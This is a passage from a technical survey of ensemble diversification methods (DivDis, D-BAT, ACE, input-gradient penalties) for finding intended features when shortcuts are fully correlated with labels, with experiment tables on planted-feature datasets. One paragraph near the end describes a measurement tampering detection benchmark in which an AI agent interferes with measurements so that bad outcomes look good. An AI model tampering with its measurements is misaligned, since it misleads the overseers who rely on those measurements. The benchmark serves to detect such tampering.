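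### Picking a head with a few labels

Once the heads disagree, a user needs only a few labels to choose between them. DivDis ranks the target inputs by the total difference between the heads' predictions, asks a person to label the top few, and keeps the head with the most correct answers. On Waterbirds-CC and one version of CelebA-CC, Lee and colleagues compared this with two methods that use labelled target examples for further training. One added the examples to the training set. The other trained a network on the original data, then retrained its last layer on a balanced set of labelled target examples. DivDis performed better with 4 labels than either method did with 128.

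The advantage comes partly from the fact that choosing between two finished heads takes one bit of information from the labels, while retraining has to learn the new feature from the same labels.

A single model would also be a poor guide to which inputs to label. *Active learning* methods often request labels for the inputs a model is least sure about. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) explains that this fails under spurious correlation because a model that has learned the shortcut can be both wrong and highly confident where training data are sparse. A classifier that relies on the background would confidently label a cow on sand as a camel, so these methods would not select that photograph for labelling. DivDis would rank it near the top because a head that relies on the animal and a head that relies on the background would strongly disagree about it.

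Choosing the right head sometimes requires no target labels. Lee and colleagues made heat maps of the regions in the digit and vehicle images that most affected each head's output. One head depended on the digit and the other on the vehicle, even for a training image on which both gave the same answer. A person who knows that the vehicle is the intended feature can pick the right head from the heat maps for that one image. This works best when the features occupy different parts of the picture, so a heat map would be less help in separating a digit's colour from its shape.

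### An independent rerun

Benoit and colleagues reran DivDis and D-BAT using the original published code. They varied the network's architecture and pretraining, and scored only the best member. On Waterbirds-CC and a dataset of household objects, the best and second-best networks were 10 to 20 percentage points apart, and no network was the best on both. Accuracy on a standard image benchmark did not predict which network would do well.

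With the second-best network on Waterbirds-CC, D-BAT classified 57.1% of the worst cell correctly and DivDis 49.4%. Adding the full 20 points would bring DivDis to about 69%, so the rerun seems to have fallen short of the original 82.4%. Differences in training settings may explain some of the gap, and the DivDis figure varied by about 10 points between runs. Even so, DivDis will probably be less reliable on a new dataset than the original table suggests.

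Extra members did not make up for a worse network. D-BAT stayed at 57.1% with two to five members, so no later model beat the better of the first two. DivDis scored between 48.4% and 51.7% with no clear trend, and its performance dropped as the number of heads grew towards 64.

### ACE against the earlier methods

Daniels and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest comparison of the three methods. They used six datasets with complete correlation: a toy grid of points, digits joined to clothing, digits joined to vehicles, Waterbirds-CC, CelebA-CC and a two-label version of MultiNLI-CC. For each dataset, they built target sets with mix rates of 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and trained every method with three random seeds, for a total of 90 runs per method. All ensembles had two members. To score a method, they used true labels to match members to features, averaged the accuracy on the intended and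 spurious features, and subtracted the score of ordinary training.

Daniels and colleagues ran ACE with two settings of the minimum mix rate. With a minimum of 0.1, ACE did best of all the methods when the true mix rate was 0.1, but its lead disappeared as the rate rose. With a minimum of 0.5, it did best at every mix rate from 0.5 up, but poorly below that. DivDis peaked at a mix rate of 0.5 and D-BAT at 1, in line with the target sets their penalties assume. D-BAT's median gain was low at every mix rate. Daniels and colleagues attribute this to datasets whose two features are about equally simple, where the first model learns a blend of both and the second has no clean shortcut to avoid.

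DivDis also covered the two features unevenly. On Waterbirds-CC and CelebA-CC, its heads were more accurate on the intended feature than on the shortcut, although models trained the ordinary way rely more on the shortcut. This imbalance lowers the ensemble's coverage, but it doesn't matter to someone who only wants a bird classifier.

The comparison probably favours ACE somewhat. ACE's developers ran it and tuned the methods by total loss on held-out labelled and unlabelled data. This avoids using target labels, but they acknowledge that it suits ACE better than the other two methods, whose penalties are not on a comparable scale. They made an exception for D-BAT, choosing when to stop training by its loss on labelled data alone. The pattern across mix rates is more convincing than the exact ranking, because Benoit and colleagues independently found the same peaks for DivDis and D-BAT.

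Daniels and colleagues also note a limitation that all these methods share. Heads can fit the labelled data but learn to disagree based on something unrelated to any feature of interest. ACE reduces the pressure to do this by encouraging disagreement on only a minority of target inputs, but it cannot distinguish a meaningful disagreement from an arbitrary one.

### Recent work on the disagreement penalty

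Ideally, training would maximise the number of target inputs on which two models give different answers. That count changes in jumps, so gradient methods can't optimise it, and every method uses a smooth loss instead. In *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) proved that two widely used losses can fail even with unlimited data. A model can minimise the smooth loss perfectly and still disagree on fewer target inputs than it could have with the same agreement on the training data. Their replacement provably avoids this problem, and it found more of this disagreement than the older losses in almost 80% of the cases they tested.

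Marchant and colleagues point out that D-BAT's loss, which was not one of the two, also lacks this guarantee. The flaw probably matters little for planted features with two labels. If the first model is fully confident, D-BAT's penalty is the ordinary classification loss with the first model's answer reversed, and that loss behaves well. The concern is more serious with many labels. Marchant and colleagues' experiments measured error bounds and the detection of harmful shifts, so they don't show whether the new loss improves coverage. A better optimiser might also find arbitrary disagreements more efficiently.

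*Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) applies the same agree-and-disagree method to a different problem, recognising remote-sensing images unlike those in the training set. Each training image is blurred with a probability of 30%, and the network's several heads learn the correct labels on the sharp images and learn to disagree on the blurred ones. This needs no separate target set, which makes it much easier to use. But it would not help with the cows and camels, because the animal and the background in a blurred photograph of a cow on grass still indicate the same label. Heads that disagree about that photograph must be using something other than the difference between those two features.

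## Coverage when more than two features are planted

Each planted feature beyond the second makes coverage much harder, because the number of rules that fit the training data grows far faster than the number of features. With $F$ two-valued features, the grid has $2^F$ cells, and the training labels fix a rule's answer in only two of them. The other cells are free, so $2^{2^F-2}$ rules fit perfectly even if we count only those that depend on nothing but the planted features:

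| Planted features | Conflict cells | Rules that fit | Rules that follow one feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 64 | 3 |
| 4 | 14 | 16,384 | 4 |

DivDis's penalty for statistically dependent answers also becomes less selective. In the cow and camel example, the animal rule and the background rule are the only rules that fit the training data and output both labels equally often on a balanced target set. Suppose we add a third feature, so that every cow in the training data is photographed by day and every camel by night. The rule "cow if an odd number of the three features point to cow" fits the training data, outputs both labels equally often on a balanced target set, and is independent of each single feature. An ensemble could learn this rule instead of the animal rule without penalty. Only simplicity bias makes such a convoluted rule unlikely.

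### Four pictures in one image

Teney and colleagues planted four features in their collages. Each collage tiles a handwritten digit (MNIST), a photographed house number (SVHN), an item of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and a photograph of a vehicle (CIFAR-10). One label goes with two 0s, a pullover and a car, and the other with two 1s, a coat and a truck. The researchers made the collages greyscale and shrank each to 16 by 16 pixels. They generated 51,200 training collages and four test sets of 10,240. In each test set, only one part matches the label and the other three are random.

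Their training method compares the members' *input gradients*. A model's input gradient lists how much its output would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. A model that reads the digit has large entries for the digit's pixels and entries near zero everywhere else. For members $f_i$ and $f_j$, the penalty at a training input $x$ is the dot product

$$\delta_{ij}(x) = \nabla_x f_i(x) \cdot \nabla_x f_j(x),$$

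where $f_i(x)$ is the score that member $i$ gives to its predicted label. Training minimises the usual loss of every member plus $\lambda$ times the sum of these penalties over all pairs and all training inputs.

In a collage with four parts and one pixel per part, a model that uses only the digit might have the gradient $(2,0,0,0)$. The dot product of this gradient with itself is 4. Its dot product is 2 with the gradient of a model that uses all four parts equally, $(1,1,1,1)$, and 0 with the gradient of a model that uses only the vehicle, $(0,0,0,2)$.

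Unlike D-BAT, DivDis and ACE, this method uses only the training set. Teney and colleagues explain why with a first-order approximation. For a new input $x$ near a training input $x_k$,

$$f_i(x) \approx f_i(x_k) + (x - x_k)\cdot\nabla_x f_i(x_k).$$

The labels force all members to agree on the first term. The penalty makes their second terms differ, so their predictions move apart as inputs get further from the training data.

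The penalty doesn't always make models use different parts of the collage, since two models can use different pixels of the same digit and still have a dot product of zero. When Teney and colleagues trained models one after another, each new model used another pixel of the digit, and none moved to a different part of the collage, however many they trained. Training all the models at once solved this. D-BAT, by contrast, works better when the models are trained in sequence.

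With 32 models trained together, every one of five runs produced models that used each of the four parts. The table takes the best model for each part and gives its accuracy on all four test sets:

| Best model for | Digit | House number | Clothing | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | 95.4% | 49.6% | 50.6% | 49.8% |
| House number | 51.0% | 79.3% | 52.2% | 51.4% |
| Clothing | 50.6% | 50.4% | 69.0% | 52.6% |
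| Vehicle | 50.4% | 50.3% | 56.1% | 59.6% |

The cross-scores show whether any of these models blends several parts instead of following one. A model that read all four parts, followed the majority and guessed on ties would match each part 68.75% of the time, close to the clothing specialist's 69.0%. The cross-scores in the table rule out a blend for three of the four models. The vehicle model is partly a blend, since it also scores 56.1% on clothing.

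### Coverage is worst for the hardest feature

Lee and colleagues ran DivDis on the same collages and compared it with the published results for the gradient penalty. The table gives the best member's accuracy on each part. The rows for 32 and 96 models come from the original gradient penalty paper, which also reports the same figures for 8 and 16 models.

| | Digit (MNIST) | House number (SVHN) | Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | Vehicle (CIFAR-10) |
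|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-feature ceiling | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |
| DivDis, 2 heads | 98.1% | 66.5% | 62.5% | 51.5% |
| DivDis, 4 heads | 99.4% | 75.1% | 66.1% | 53.4% |
| Gradient penalty, 8 models | 97.3% | 82.1% | 59.6% | 55.8% |
| Gradient penalty, 16 models | 96.6% | 72.1% | 64.6% | 58.4% |
| Gradient penalty, 32 models | 95.6% | 81.8% | 69.2% | 61.1% |
| Gradient penalty, 96 models | 95.8% | 84.7% | 71.7% | 61.7% |

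The normalised score (0 for chance, 1 for the ceiling) allows for how hard each part is to recognise:

| | Digit | House number | Clothing | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DivDis, 4 heads | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gradient penalty, 16 models | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Gradient penalty, 96 models | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.63 |

Coverage still falls from left to right in every row, in the same order as the ceilings. With four heads, DivDis covers the digit almost completely and the vehicle hardly at all. Lee and colleagues call it competitive with up to 16 models trained with the gradient penalty, which the average scores of 0.60 and 0.62 support but the smallest scores, 0.18 and 0.45, do not. If the vehicle were the intended feature, the 16 models would be a much better ensemble. DivDis also had the advantage of unlabelled collages with all four parts decorrelated, which the gradient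 penalty did not have, but it used far fewer weights (3,496 compared with 54,304).

Two heads cannot cover four features. On decorrelated collages, a head that matches the digit 98.1% of the time can match any other part at most about 52% of the time. The 66.5% on house numbers and the 62.5% on clothing must therefore both come from the other head, which blended those two features.

Going from 8 models to 96 helped most with clothing and vehicles. The drop on house numbers between 8 and 16 models is probably noise, as Teney and colleagues say, because the standard deviations over five runs were 6.0 and 10.3 points. Luck in picking the best of 96 models doesn't explain the gains, since the best of 96 random guessers would average only about 51.2% on a test set this large. But the returns diminish quickly, and tripling the collection from 32 models to 96 added only 0.6 points on vehicles. Teney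 and colleagues don't guarantee that a collection will include the intended feature, and they warn that too many models could split one good solution among them, so that no single model implements all of it.

**Shared weights.** When Lee and colleagues made the gradient-penalty models share every layer but the last, as DivDis heads do, 16 models got 99.7% on the digit and no more than 50.8% on anything else, and 32 models did no better. The method can still work with a shared network, as it did in Teney and colleagues' own experiments on photographs. Their network was trained and frozen beforehand, so it probably represented many features before the models began to differ.

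**Larger images.** Lee and colleagues also doubled the collages' height and width. The results for DivDis with four heads barely changed, at 96.5%, 73.0%, 69.2% and 52.7%. The gradient penalty failed, and none of its 16 models got more than 52.0% on any part except the digit. A faulty reimplementation is unlikely to be the cause, because the same code did slightly better than the published results on the small collages. The digit has 256 pixels in the larger collages instead of 64, which gives the models many more ways to identify it from separate pixels.

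Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, describe a more general version of this problem. The number of models with mutually perpendicular gradients grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions, but natural images vary in far fewer directions than they have pixels. Two models can therefore differ only in directions that no natural image follows, and give the same answer on every real picture. The paper adds a second penalty,

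$$\left\lVert \operatorname{proj}(\nabla_x f) - \nabla_x f \right\rVert^2,$$

where $\operatorname{proj}$ keeps only the part of the gradient that lies along directions in which natural images vary. This reduces the number of models needed. It also brings back the need for unlabelled images, ideally of the kind expected in use, to learn those directions.

In the same paper, Teney and colleagues predict that D-BAT and DivDis would do badly on the collages because each trains only two models. Both methods allow more than two, and DivDis with four heads did reasonably well on house numbers and clothing but badly on the vehicle, as predicted.

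### Several properties of one object

Comparing gradients pixel by pixel suits collages, whose parts occupy separate regions, but colour and shape usually occupy the same pixels. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) introduced a test for such features, named after the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which a person must work out which property of the cards to sort by. Their images show one simple object on a black background. In training, each of three labels has its own colour, shape, scale and orientation, so only 3 of the 81 possible combinations appear. All 81 appear at test time, and a model that follows one cue perfectly scores 33.3% on each of the others.

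Scimeca and colleagues trained three types of network from ten random starts each, and all of them followed colour almost perfectly. Two types ignored everything else, while the third, a residual network, also followed scale, shape and orientation a little, in that order. When the researchers left colour out of the design, the networks followed scale instead. They also found that networks that follow the preferred cue fill a far larger volume of the space of possible weights, which helps explain why new random seeds so rarely produce networks that follow other cues.

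On photographs of faces, where ethnicity, gender and age all predicted the label, the networks relied most on ethnicity. None of the three cues fully accounted for the networks' accuracy on images like those in training, and Scimeca and colleagues suspect a further, unlabelled shortcut. But a blend of the three cues would produce the same pattern. A model that followed the majority of three two-valued cues would be right whenever all three agreed, but would match each cue in only 75% of the possible combinations.

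### Generating the missing combinations

Disagreement methods need conflict examples, which may be expensive to collect. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles*, Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues (2023) generate them with a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn random noise into images. Although they trained it only on images in which all the cues agreed, it produced new combinations of colour and shape.

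The diffusion model was useful only after an intermediate amount of training. After very little training, it produced many new combinations but poor images, and after a great deal, it reproduced the training combinations almost exactly. To find the useful period on the coloured shapes, the researchers used a classifier trained on every combination, which an experimenter without conflict examples would not have. They suggest watching the ensemble's diversity and its accuracy on held-out training-like images instead.

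They then trained 100 networks to fit the real training images and disagree on 3,000 generated images. For comparison, they repeated this with real conflict examples. The table shows how many of the 100 networks relied mainly on each cue, for two of the five disagreement penalties they tried. The independence penalty is adapted from DivDis, and the distance penalty rewards outputs far from the ensemble's average.

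| Images used for disagreement | Penalty | Colour | Orientation | Scale | Shape | Mean accuracy, matching images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Real | independence | 86 | 1 | 11 | 2 | 81.8% |
| Real | squared distance | 84 | 2 | 13 | 1 | 72.9% |
| Generated | independence | 94 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 91.6% |
| Generated | squared distance | 93 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 76.2% |

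Every cue in the last row has at least two networks, but these counts don't establish full coverage. Scimeca and colleagues assign each network to the cue on which it scores highest, with no minimum score, so a network assigned to shape might be barely better than guessing. Many networks also stopped fitting the training data, as the last column shows, and a network that gets training-like images wrong is not a data-consistent hypothesis. The ensemble's accuracy on the cues other than colour rose by only about 3 to 8 percentage points, depending on the penalty. These results are much weaker evidence of coverage than the collage results.

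Generated images did about as well as real ones on the coloured shapes but less well on faces. With the most effective penalty, 38 of 100 networks moved away from ethnicity when the conflict examples were real, and 23 when they were generated. Nearly all of them moved to gender. Only two networks moved to age, the least preferred cue, with real images, and none did with generated ones.

### Suppressing one shortcut can strengthen another

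An ensemble member that moves away from the easiest shortcut may move to another shortcut instead of the intended feature. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) studied this in single models in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*. Each image in their UrbanCars dataset shows a car pasted onto a background, with a second object beside it. The task is to tell urban body types, such as sedans, from country ones, such as trucks. Urban cars usually appear with alleys and fire hydrants, and country cars with forest roads and cows. The background and the object each match the car in 95% of training images, independently of each other, so both match in 90.25% of images and neither matches in 0.25%.

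The table shows how accuracy changes, in percentage points, when one or both shortcuts conflict with the car. Group DRO, which minimises the loss on the worst cell, requires information about which cell each training image belongs to. Li and colleagues varied how much of this information they provided.

| Method | Labels revealed | Background conflicts | Object conflicts | Both conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
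| Ordinary training | none | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Group DRO | background | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Group DRO | object | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Group DRO | both | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |

Correcting for the background shortcut alone more than doubled the loss from a conflicting object, and correcting for the object shortcut alone doubled the loss from a conflicting background. Three other methods that use shortcut labels showed the same pattern. The ordinary network evidently used both shortcuts, because its loss when both conflicted was far larger than the sum of the two separate losses. *MiMu* (2025) describes a related mixture on ImageNet photographs, with a strong background shortcut and a weak watermark shortcut. A model trained with both shortcuts usually performed better than one trained with only the background shortcut and worse than one trained with only the watermark.

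Methods that infer the shortcut from a network's early mistakes also failed on UrbanCars, and Li and colleagues traced the failure to the order in which the network learns the shortcuts. After one pass through the data, an ordinary network's answers matched the background 82.6% of the time and the object 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. *Just Train Twice* therefore reduced reliance on the background but increased reliance on the object when its first model stopped after one pass. Stopping after two passes had the opposite effect.

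The problem also occurs with features that nobody planted. Li and colleagues noticed that many training images labelled "carton" in ImageNet, a widely used photograph collection, carry a watermark in Chinese characters. Adding a similar watermark to all the validation images cut a standard network's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. Training on restyled images, which is meant to reduce reliance on texture, slightly worsened the watermark's effect on cartons.

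Their remedy is a kind of ensemble, and it requires someone to list the shortcuts first. It has one output layer for each known type of shortcut, trained on images in which that shortcut has been altered, and another classifier that weights the layers. On UrbanCars, its accuracy fell by only 2.1 points with a conflicting background, 2.7 with a conflicting object and 5.9 with both.

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, explains the effect with a linear model in which features vote. Each feature has a salience $s$, and the model classifies an input correctly when

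$$s_{\text{intended}} + \sum_{\text{agree}} s_j - \sum_{\text{conflict}} s_j > 0,$$

where the sums run over the shortcuts that still predict the label in training. If a shortcut agrees with the label in a share $\rho$ of the training data, its salience is $\ln\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$, or 2.9 at 95%. Under complete correlation this would be infinite, and for noiseless data Alavi uses the square of the feature's magnitude instead.

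Suppose the car's body has a salience of 2, the background 3 and the object 2.5 (invented values). When only the object conflicts, the total is 2 + 3 − 2.5 = 2.5, and the model is right. If we then randomise the background in training, it no longer contributes to the total, which falls to 2 − 2.5 = −0.5, and the model is wrong. It had been right on these images only because the background agreed with the label. For images on which both shortcuts conflict, the total rises from −3.5 to −0.5, so randomising the background improves the worst case but harms some other groups.

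Alavi tested this on photographs of cats and dogs with four planted shortcuts: a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating. Randomising one shortcut lowered accuracy by an average of 32.7 points in the groups where that shortcut had agreed with the label and another still conflicted. An extended experiment used eight shortcuts and randomised the original four in training. Accuracy fell by 42.4 points on images where only the remaining four conflicted, so randomising some shortcuts did not protect the model from the others.

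In the eight-shortcut experiment, changing a single shortcut rarely changed a prediction, because the other seven still pointed to the original one. In three of five runs, a test based on changed predictions detected no shortcuts, although the model was using all eight. A test based on changes in the model's confidence detected all of them. An experimenter who plants many features should therefore decorrelate them all at once in the test set, as the collage tests do, rather than flip them one at a time.

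## What the experimenter's knowledge contributes to the score

When the intended feature and the shortcut are completely correlated in the training data, the labels fit both equally well. If an ensemble learns the intended feature anyway, something besides the labels must explain it. In a planted test, much of the explanation is that the experimenter knows both features when building the target set, choosing the network and the number of members, and tuning the training. A user who doesn't know the shortcut can't do the same, so planted tests may overstate how well the methods would work for that user.

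### Conflict examples without labels

An unlabelled target set can reveal the labels. Suppose D-BAT's first model uses only the background, predicting "cow" for grass and "camel" for sand, and every target photograph shows a cow on sand or a camel on grass. The first model is then wrong every time. D-BAT trains the second model to give the opposite answer, which is always correct because there are only two labels. The second model is in effect trained on correctly labelled conflict examples.

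At a mix rate of $r$, the reversed answers are correct for only a share $r$ of the target photographs. At a mix rate of zero, the target set contains no information about the difference between the features. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) proves a similar limit for invariant learning, which compares labelled data from several environments to find features that predict the label in all of them. If the spurious feature behaves the same way in every environment, the intended features can be impossible to identify even with unlimited data.

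Pagliardini and colleagues tested how much D-BAT depends on target images being similar to the test images. For the digit and vehicle images, they kept the 0s and 1s in the target set but replaced the cars and trucks with other CIFAR-10 classes, such as frogs and cats. For the digit and clothing images, they likewise kept the digits and replaced the clothing with other types of clothing. For Colored MNIST, they removed the digits 5 to 9 from the training and test sets and used them, in random colours, as the target set.

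| Intended feature | Ordinary training | D-BAT, target like test | D-BAT, target from other classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 50.0% | 73.3% | 58.0% |
| Clothing | 52.9% | 94.8% | 89.0% |
| Digit shape | 12.3% (27.1% with five digits) | 90.2% | 90.1% |

On vehicles, D-BAT kept only about a third of its gain over ordinary training. A second model can disagree with the first about frogs and cats in many ways that don't help it tell cars from trucks. On clothing, D-BAT kept 86% of its gain. The digit result looks unaffected, but the two scores aren't directly comparable because telling five digits apart is easier than telling ten apart.

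Even the substitute target sets depended on what the experimenters knew. They knew the digit was the shortcut in the joined images, so they kept it and varied what appeared next to it. They also knew to randomise the colours in Colored MNIST.

The same issue arises with real data. For the chest X-rays, where a drain can act as a shortcut for a collapsed lung, Lee and colleagues sampled the target set so that half the images showed a drain. This sampling requires someone to have already identified the shortcut and annotated the images for it. On patients without a drain, DivDis raised the AUC from 0.717 to 0.737, a small gain given that the target set was built using knowledge of the shortcut. The AUC is the probability that the model scores a random patient with the disease higher than a random patient without it.

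A user may be able to collect suitable target data without knowing the shortcut. For Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals, the user needs to know only that hospitals differ. The task is to detect cancer at a hospital absent from training. Ordinary training reached 80.3%, while D-BAT reached 93.1% with unlabelled images from the test hospital and 88.8% with images from a different hospital.

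Pagliardini and colleagues also tried to do without a target set by altering training inputs slightly until the two models disagreed. This worked for points in a plane but not for images. Deep networks are so sensitive that tiny changes can usually make two models disagree even when they use the same features.

### How often the features disagree

D-BAT, DivDis and ACE also make different assumptions about how many conflict examples the target set contains. Daniels and colleagues worked out when the true pair of hypotheses, one following each feature, reaches the lowest possible value of each method's loss. For two features with two values each, they proved:

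- For D-BAT, the features must disagree on every target input.
- For DivDis, the features must be statistically independent in the target set.
- For ACE, neither quota may exceed the actual share of the conflict examples it is meant to select.

Suppose the animal is a cow in a share $a$ of the target photographs, and the background is grass in a share $b$. The two are independent when the mix rate is

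$$r^* = a(1-b) + (1-a)b.$$

If both features are balanced, $r^*$ is 0.5. In the CelebA-CC target set with a mix rate of 0.75, about 92% of the people have dark hair and 20% are men, so $r^*$ is also about 0.75. The best mix rate for DivDis therefore depends on how common each feature value is, and a user without labels may not know that.

Now take 1,000 target photographs with balanced features and a mix rate of 0.1. They include 450 cows on grass, 450 camels on sand, 50 cows on sand and 50 camels on grass. The mutual information between the animal and the background is

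$$0.9 \ln\frac{0.45}{0.25} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.05}{0.25} \approx 0.37 \text{ nats}.$$

DivDis therefore penalises the true pair more than half as heavily as two identical heads, whose penalty is 0.69 nats. To reduce the penalty to zero, the heads would have to disagree on 500 photographs, but only 100 are conflict examples. On the other 400, one head would have to call a cow on grass a camel or a camel on sand a cow, which contradicts the training labels.

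This doesn't mean that DivDis must abandon the true pair. Among the pairs of rules from the cow and camel example, it still has the lowest penalty:

| Pair of rules | Mutual information, mix rate 0.5 | Mutual information, mix rate 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Animal and background | 0 | 0.37 |
| "Both" and "either" | 0.08 | 0.43 |
| Background twice | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The danger comes from functions outside this list, such as a head that distinguishes the two datasets and makes arbitrary predictions on the target photographs. How much harm a wrong mix rate does therefore depends partly on how easily the network can learn such a function.

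Reaching the lowest possible loss isn't enough either. Daniels and colleagues point out that ordinary training passes the same test, because the true pair fits the training labels perfectly. Two copies of the background classifier also fit those labels perfectly.

Benoit and colleagues found that accuracy on the digit and vehicle images fell by up to 30 percentage points when the mix rate moved away from each method's best value (1 for D-BAT and 0.5 for DivDis). Neither adjusting the weight of the disagreement penalty nor adding more members made up for the loss.

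They also derived the size of the error for a toy task with points in a square, using a version of DivDis that trains its models one at a time. The first model follows the shortcut, and the second should learn a vertical boundary. For mix rates between 0.5 and 1, the boundary it learns tilts away from the vertical by

$$\arctan\frac{2r-1}{r}.$$

When $r = 0.5$, the tilt is zero and the second model's accuracy on points spread evenly over the square would be 100%. When $r = 0.75$, the tilt is about 34 degrees and the accuracy would be 83%. When $r = 1$, the tilt is 45 degrees, which gives the diagonal boundary that Pagliardini and colleagues objected to, and the accuracy would be 75%.

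The effect was much smaller on CelebA-CC, with hair colour as the intended feature and gender as the shortcut:

| Mix rate | D-BAT | DivDis, one model at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.6% | 84.8% |
| 0.5 | 82.8% | 86.1% |
| 0 | 74.6% | 73.2% |

Varying the mix rate between 0.5 and 1 changed accuracy by less than two points, whereas removing all conflict examples lowered it by at least eight. On this dataset, including some conflict examples mattered far more than getting their share right. A run at a mix rate of zero is a useful control for other planted tests, because it shows how well the ensemble does without conflict examples in the target set.

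### Setting a minimum

ACE needs only a lower bound on the mix rate, which is easier to guess than an exact value. But setting the bound too high harms training. With a minimum of 0.5, ACE selects 32 images from each batch of 64. If the true mix rate is 0.1, a batch contains only about six conflict examples. The other 26 or so selections must be images on which the features agree, and ACE trains one of its two heads on a wrong answer for each. This fits the poor results that Daniels and colleagues got with a minimum of 0.5 when the true rate was lower.

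They propose finding the bound without labels by training ACE with many different minimums and picking the highest one that doesn't noticeably raise the target loss on held-out data. This loss is an average over the selected images, so in theory it should stay roughly level as the minimum rises, then increase once there are too few conflict examples to fill the quotas. This signal was very strong on the joined images and moderately strong on Waterbirds-CC and CelebA-CC.

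The user still has to decide what counts as a noticeable rise. Daniels and colleagues used a threshold of 20%. They chose it using the true mix rates and test results, and they describe it as ad hoc. Whether the same threshold works on new datasets is unknown.

ACE's users also have to choose between separate quotas and a pooled one. Separate quotas did better on the datasets where the two kinds of conflict example were equally common, and the pooled quota did better on the others. An experimenter knows which case applies because they built the data.

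### The number of members and the training settings

Most planted tests with two features use two members, and nothing in the training data indicates that number. Lee and colleagues call the correct number of heads crucial for DivDis, because on the four-part collages two heads did worse than four. ACE depends on the number even more directly. With $F$ features there are $2^F - 2$ ways for them to disagree, and each has its own quota. Four features make 14 quotas, so if the user splits a minimum mix rate of 0.5 evenly among them, a batch of 64 images has room for only two images per quota.

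The weight of the disagreement penalty is harder to set without labels. Pagliardini and colleagues found that D-BAT needs a smaller weight when the target set resembles the training set, so a value that worked on one target set may fail on another.

Lee and colleagues argue that users can tune DivDis using only labelled held-out source data, which come from the same distribution as the training data. They tried a grid of settings for its two penalties on the original Waterbirds data. Settings with higher accuracy on the held-out source data also tended to have higher accuracy on the target data, both overall and in its worst cell. They saw the same pattern on CelebA.

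DivDis also needed less detailed labels for tuning than an older method, *Just Train Twice*. When tuning used average target accuracy instead of worst-cell accuracy, DivDis's worst-cell score on Waterbirds fell from 85.6% to 81.0%, while the score of *Just Train Twice* fell from 86.7% to 62.5%.

This evidence doesn't apply when the spurious feature is completely correlated with the label. In the original Waterbirds dataset, a background classifier reaches at most about 95% accuracy on source data, and a good bird classifier can beat it. In Waterbirds-CC, both can score 100%, so source accuracy can't distinguish them.

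Daniels and colleagues checked this on five completely correlated datasets. For DivDis, the loss on held-out source data had almost no correlation with test error. For ACE, the correlation was negative, so choosing the setting with the lowest source loss would tend to give a bad one. Source loss was a good guide only for D-BAT. This may be because too strong a disagreement penalty makes D-BAT's second model contradict its training labels, which raises the source loss.

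The total loss on held-out source and target data, which was used for tuning, tracked test accuracy almost perfectly for ACE. For DivDis and D-BAT, this loss worked well only when the mix rate suited the method. Tuning with it still relies on a target set that contains conflict examples.

### Labels spent on choosing

Some experimenters, including Benoit et al. and Pagliardini et al., use labelled conflict examples to pick the best ensemble member. This is reasonable for measuring coverage, but it is a problem if readers assume a user would get the same score.

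Picking one of two very different members takes few labels. The earlier calculation gave 36 for an animal classifier and a background classifier. Tuning can take far more, because the candidates are more alike. Suppose an experimenter tries 16 settings with two heads each, and the best of the 32 heads is five percentage points better than the next. The experimenter would then need about 5,700 randomly chosen labels to pick the best head, according to the same formula from Lee and colleagues. That figure is a worst-case guarantee, so fewer labels may be enough, and an experimenter might accept the second-best head. But a user with thousands of labelled target images could train on them instead.

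Knowledge about the task can sometimes replace labels. Daniels and colleagues applied ACE to measurement tampering detection, where a model has to distinguish outcomes that are really good from ones that only look good because an AI agent interfered with the measurements. In this benchmark, the agent never tampers when the outcome is really good, so every conflict example has good measurements and a bad outcome.

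Because the pattern was one-sided, the experimenters could use a single quota and fix in advance which head should output "bad" when the two disagree. That head is the tampering detector, so they needed no labelled conflict examples to find it. They set the minimum mix rate to 0.1, and about 10% of the untrusted cases were fakes. On one of two datasets, ACE came within one percentage point of the best existing method, which uses disagreements between the individual measurements as evidence of tampering. A user could know the one-sided pattern from the nature of the task, but would find it harder to know the share of fakes in advance.

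### The network and its pretraining

The choice of network affects the score as much as the disagreement penalty does. Benoit and colleagues tested ten combinations of architecture and pretraining on Waterbirds-CC. The table gives worst-cell accuracy for seven of them. A ResNet-50 is a standard image network, and a vision transformer is a newer design that processes an image as a sequence of patches. All the pretraining used ImageNet photographs, but only supervised pretraining used their labels.

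| Network | Pretraining | Ordinary training | D-BAT, second model | DivDis, better head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | none | 8.6% | 15.0% | 25.0% |
| ResNet-50 | self-supervised (MoCo-v2) | 35.6% | 36.1% | 49.4% |
| ResNet-50 | supervised | 30.1% | 67.7% | 70.5% |
| Vision transformer | none | 13.5% | 8.6% | 7.8% |
| Vision transformer | self-supervised (MAE) | 11.9% | 55.5% | 38.9% |
| Vision transformer | self-supervised (DINO) | 9.2% | 47.6% | 11.2% |
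| Vision transformer | supervised | 33.1% | 57.2% | 22.7% |

Without pretraining, neither method came close to the 50% expected from guessing. Both did best with the ResNet-50 with supervised pretraining, which their developers had also used. Switching to the second-best network lowered D-BAT's score by about 10 points and DivDis's by about 21. ImageNet's labels include dozens of bird species, so supervised pretraining had probably already taught the network something about the intended feature.

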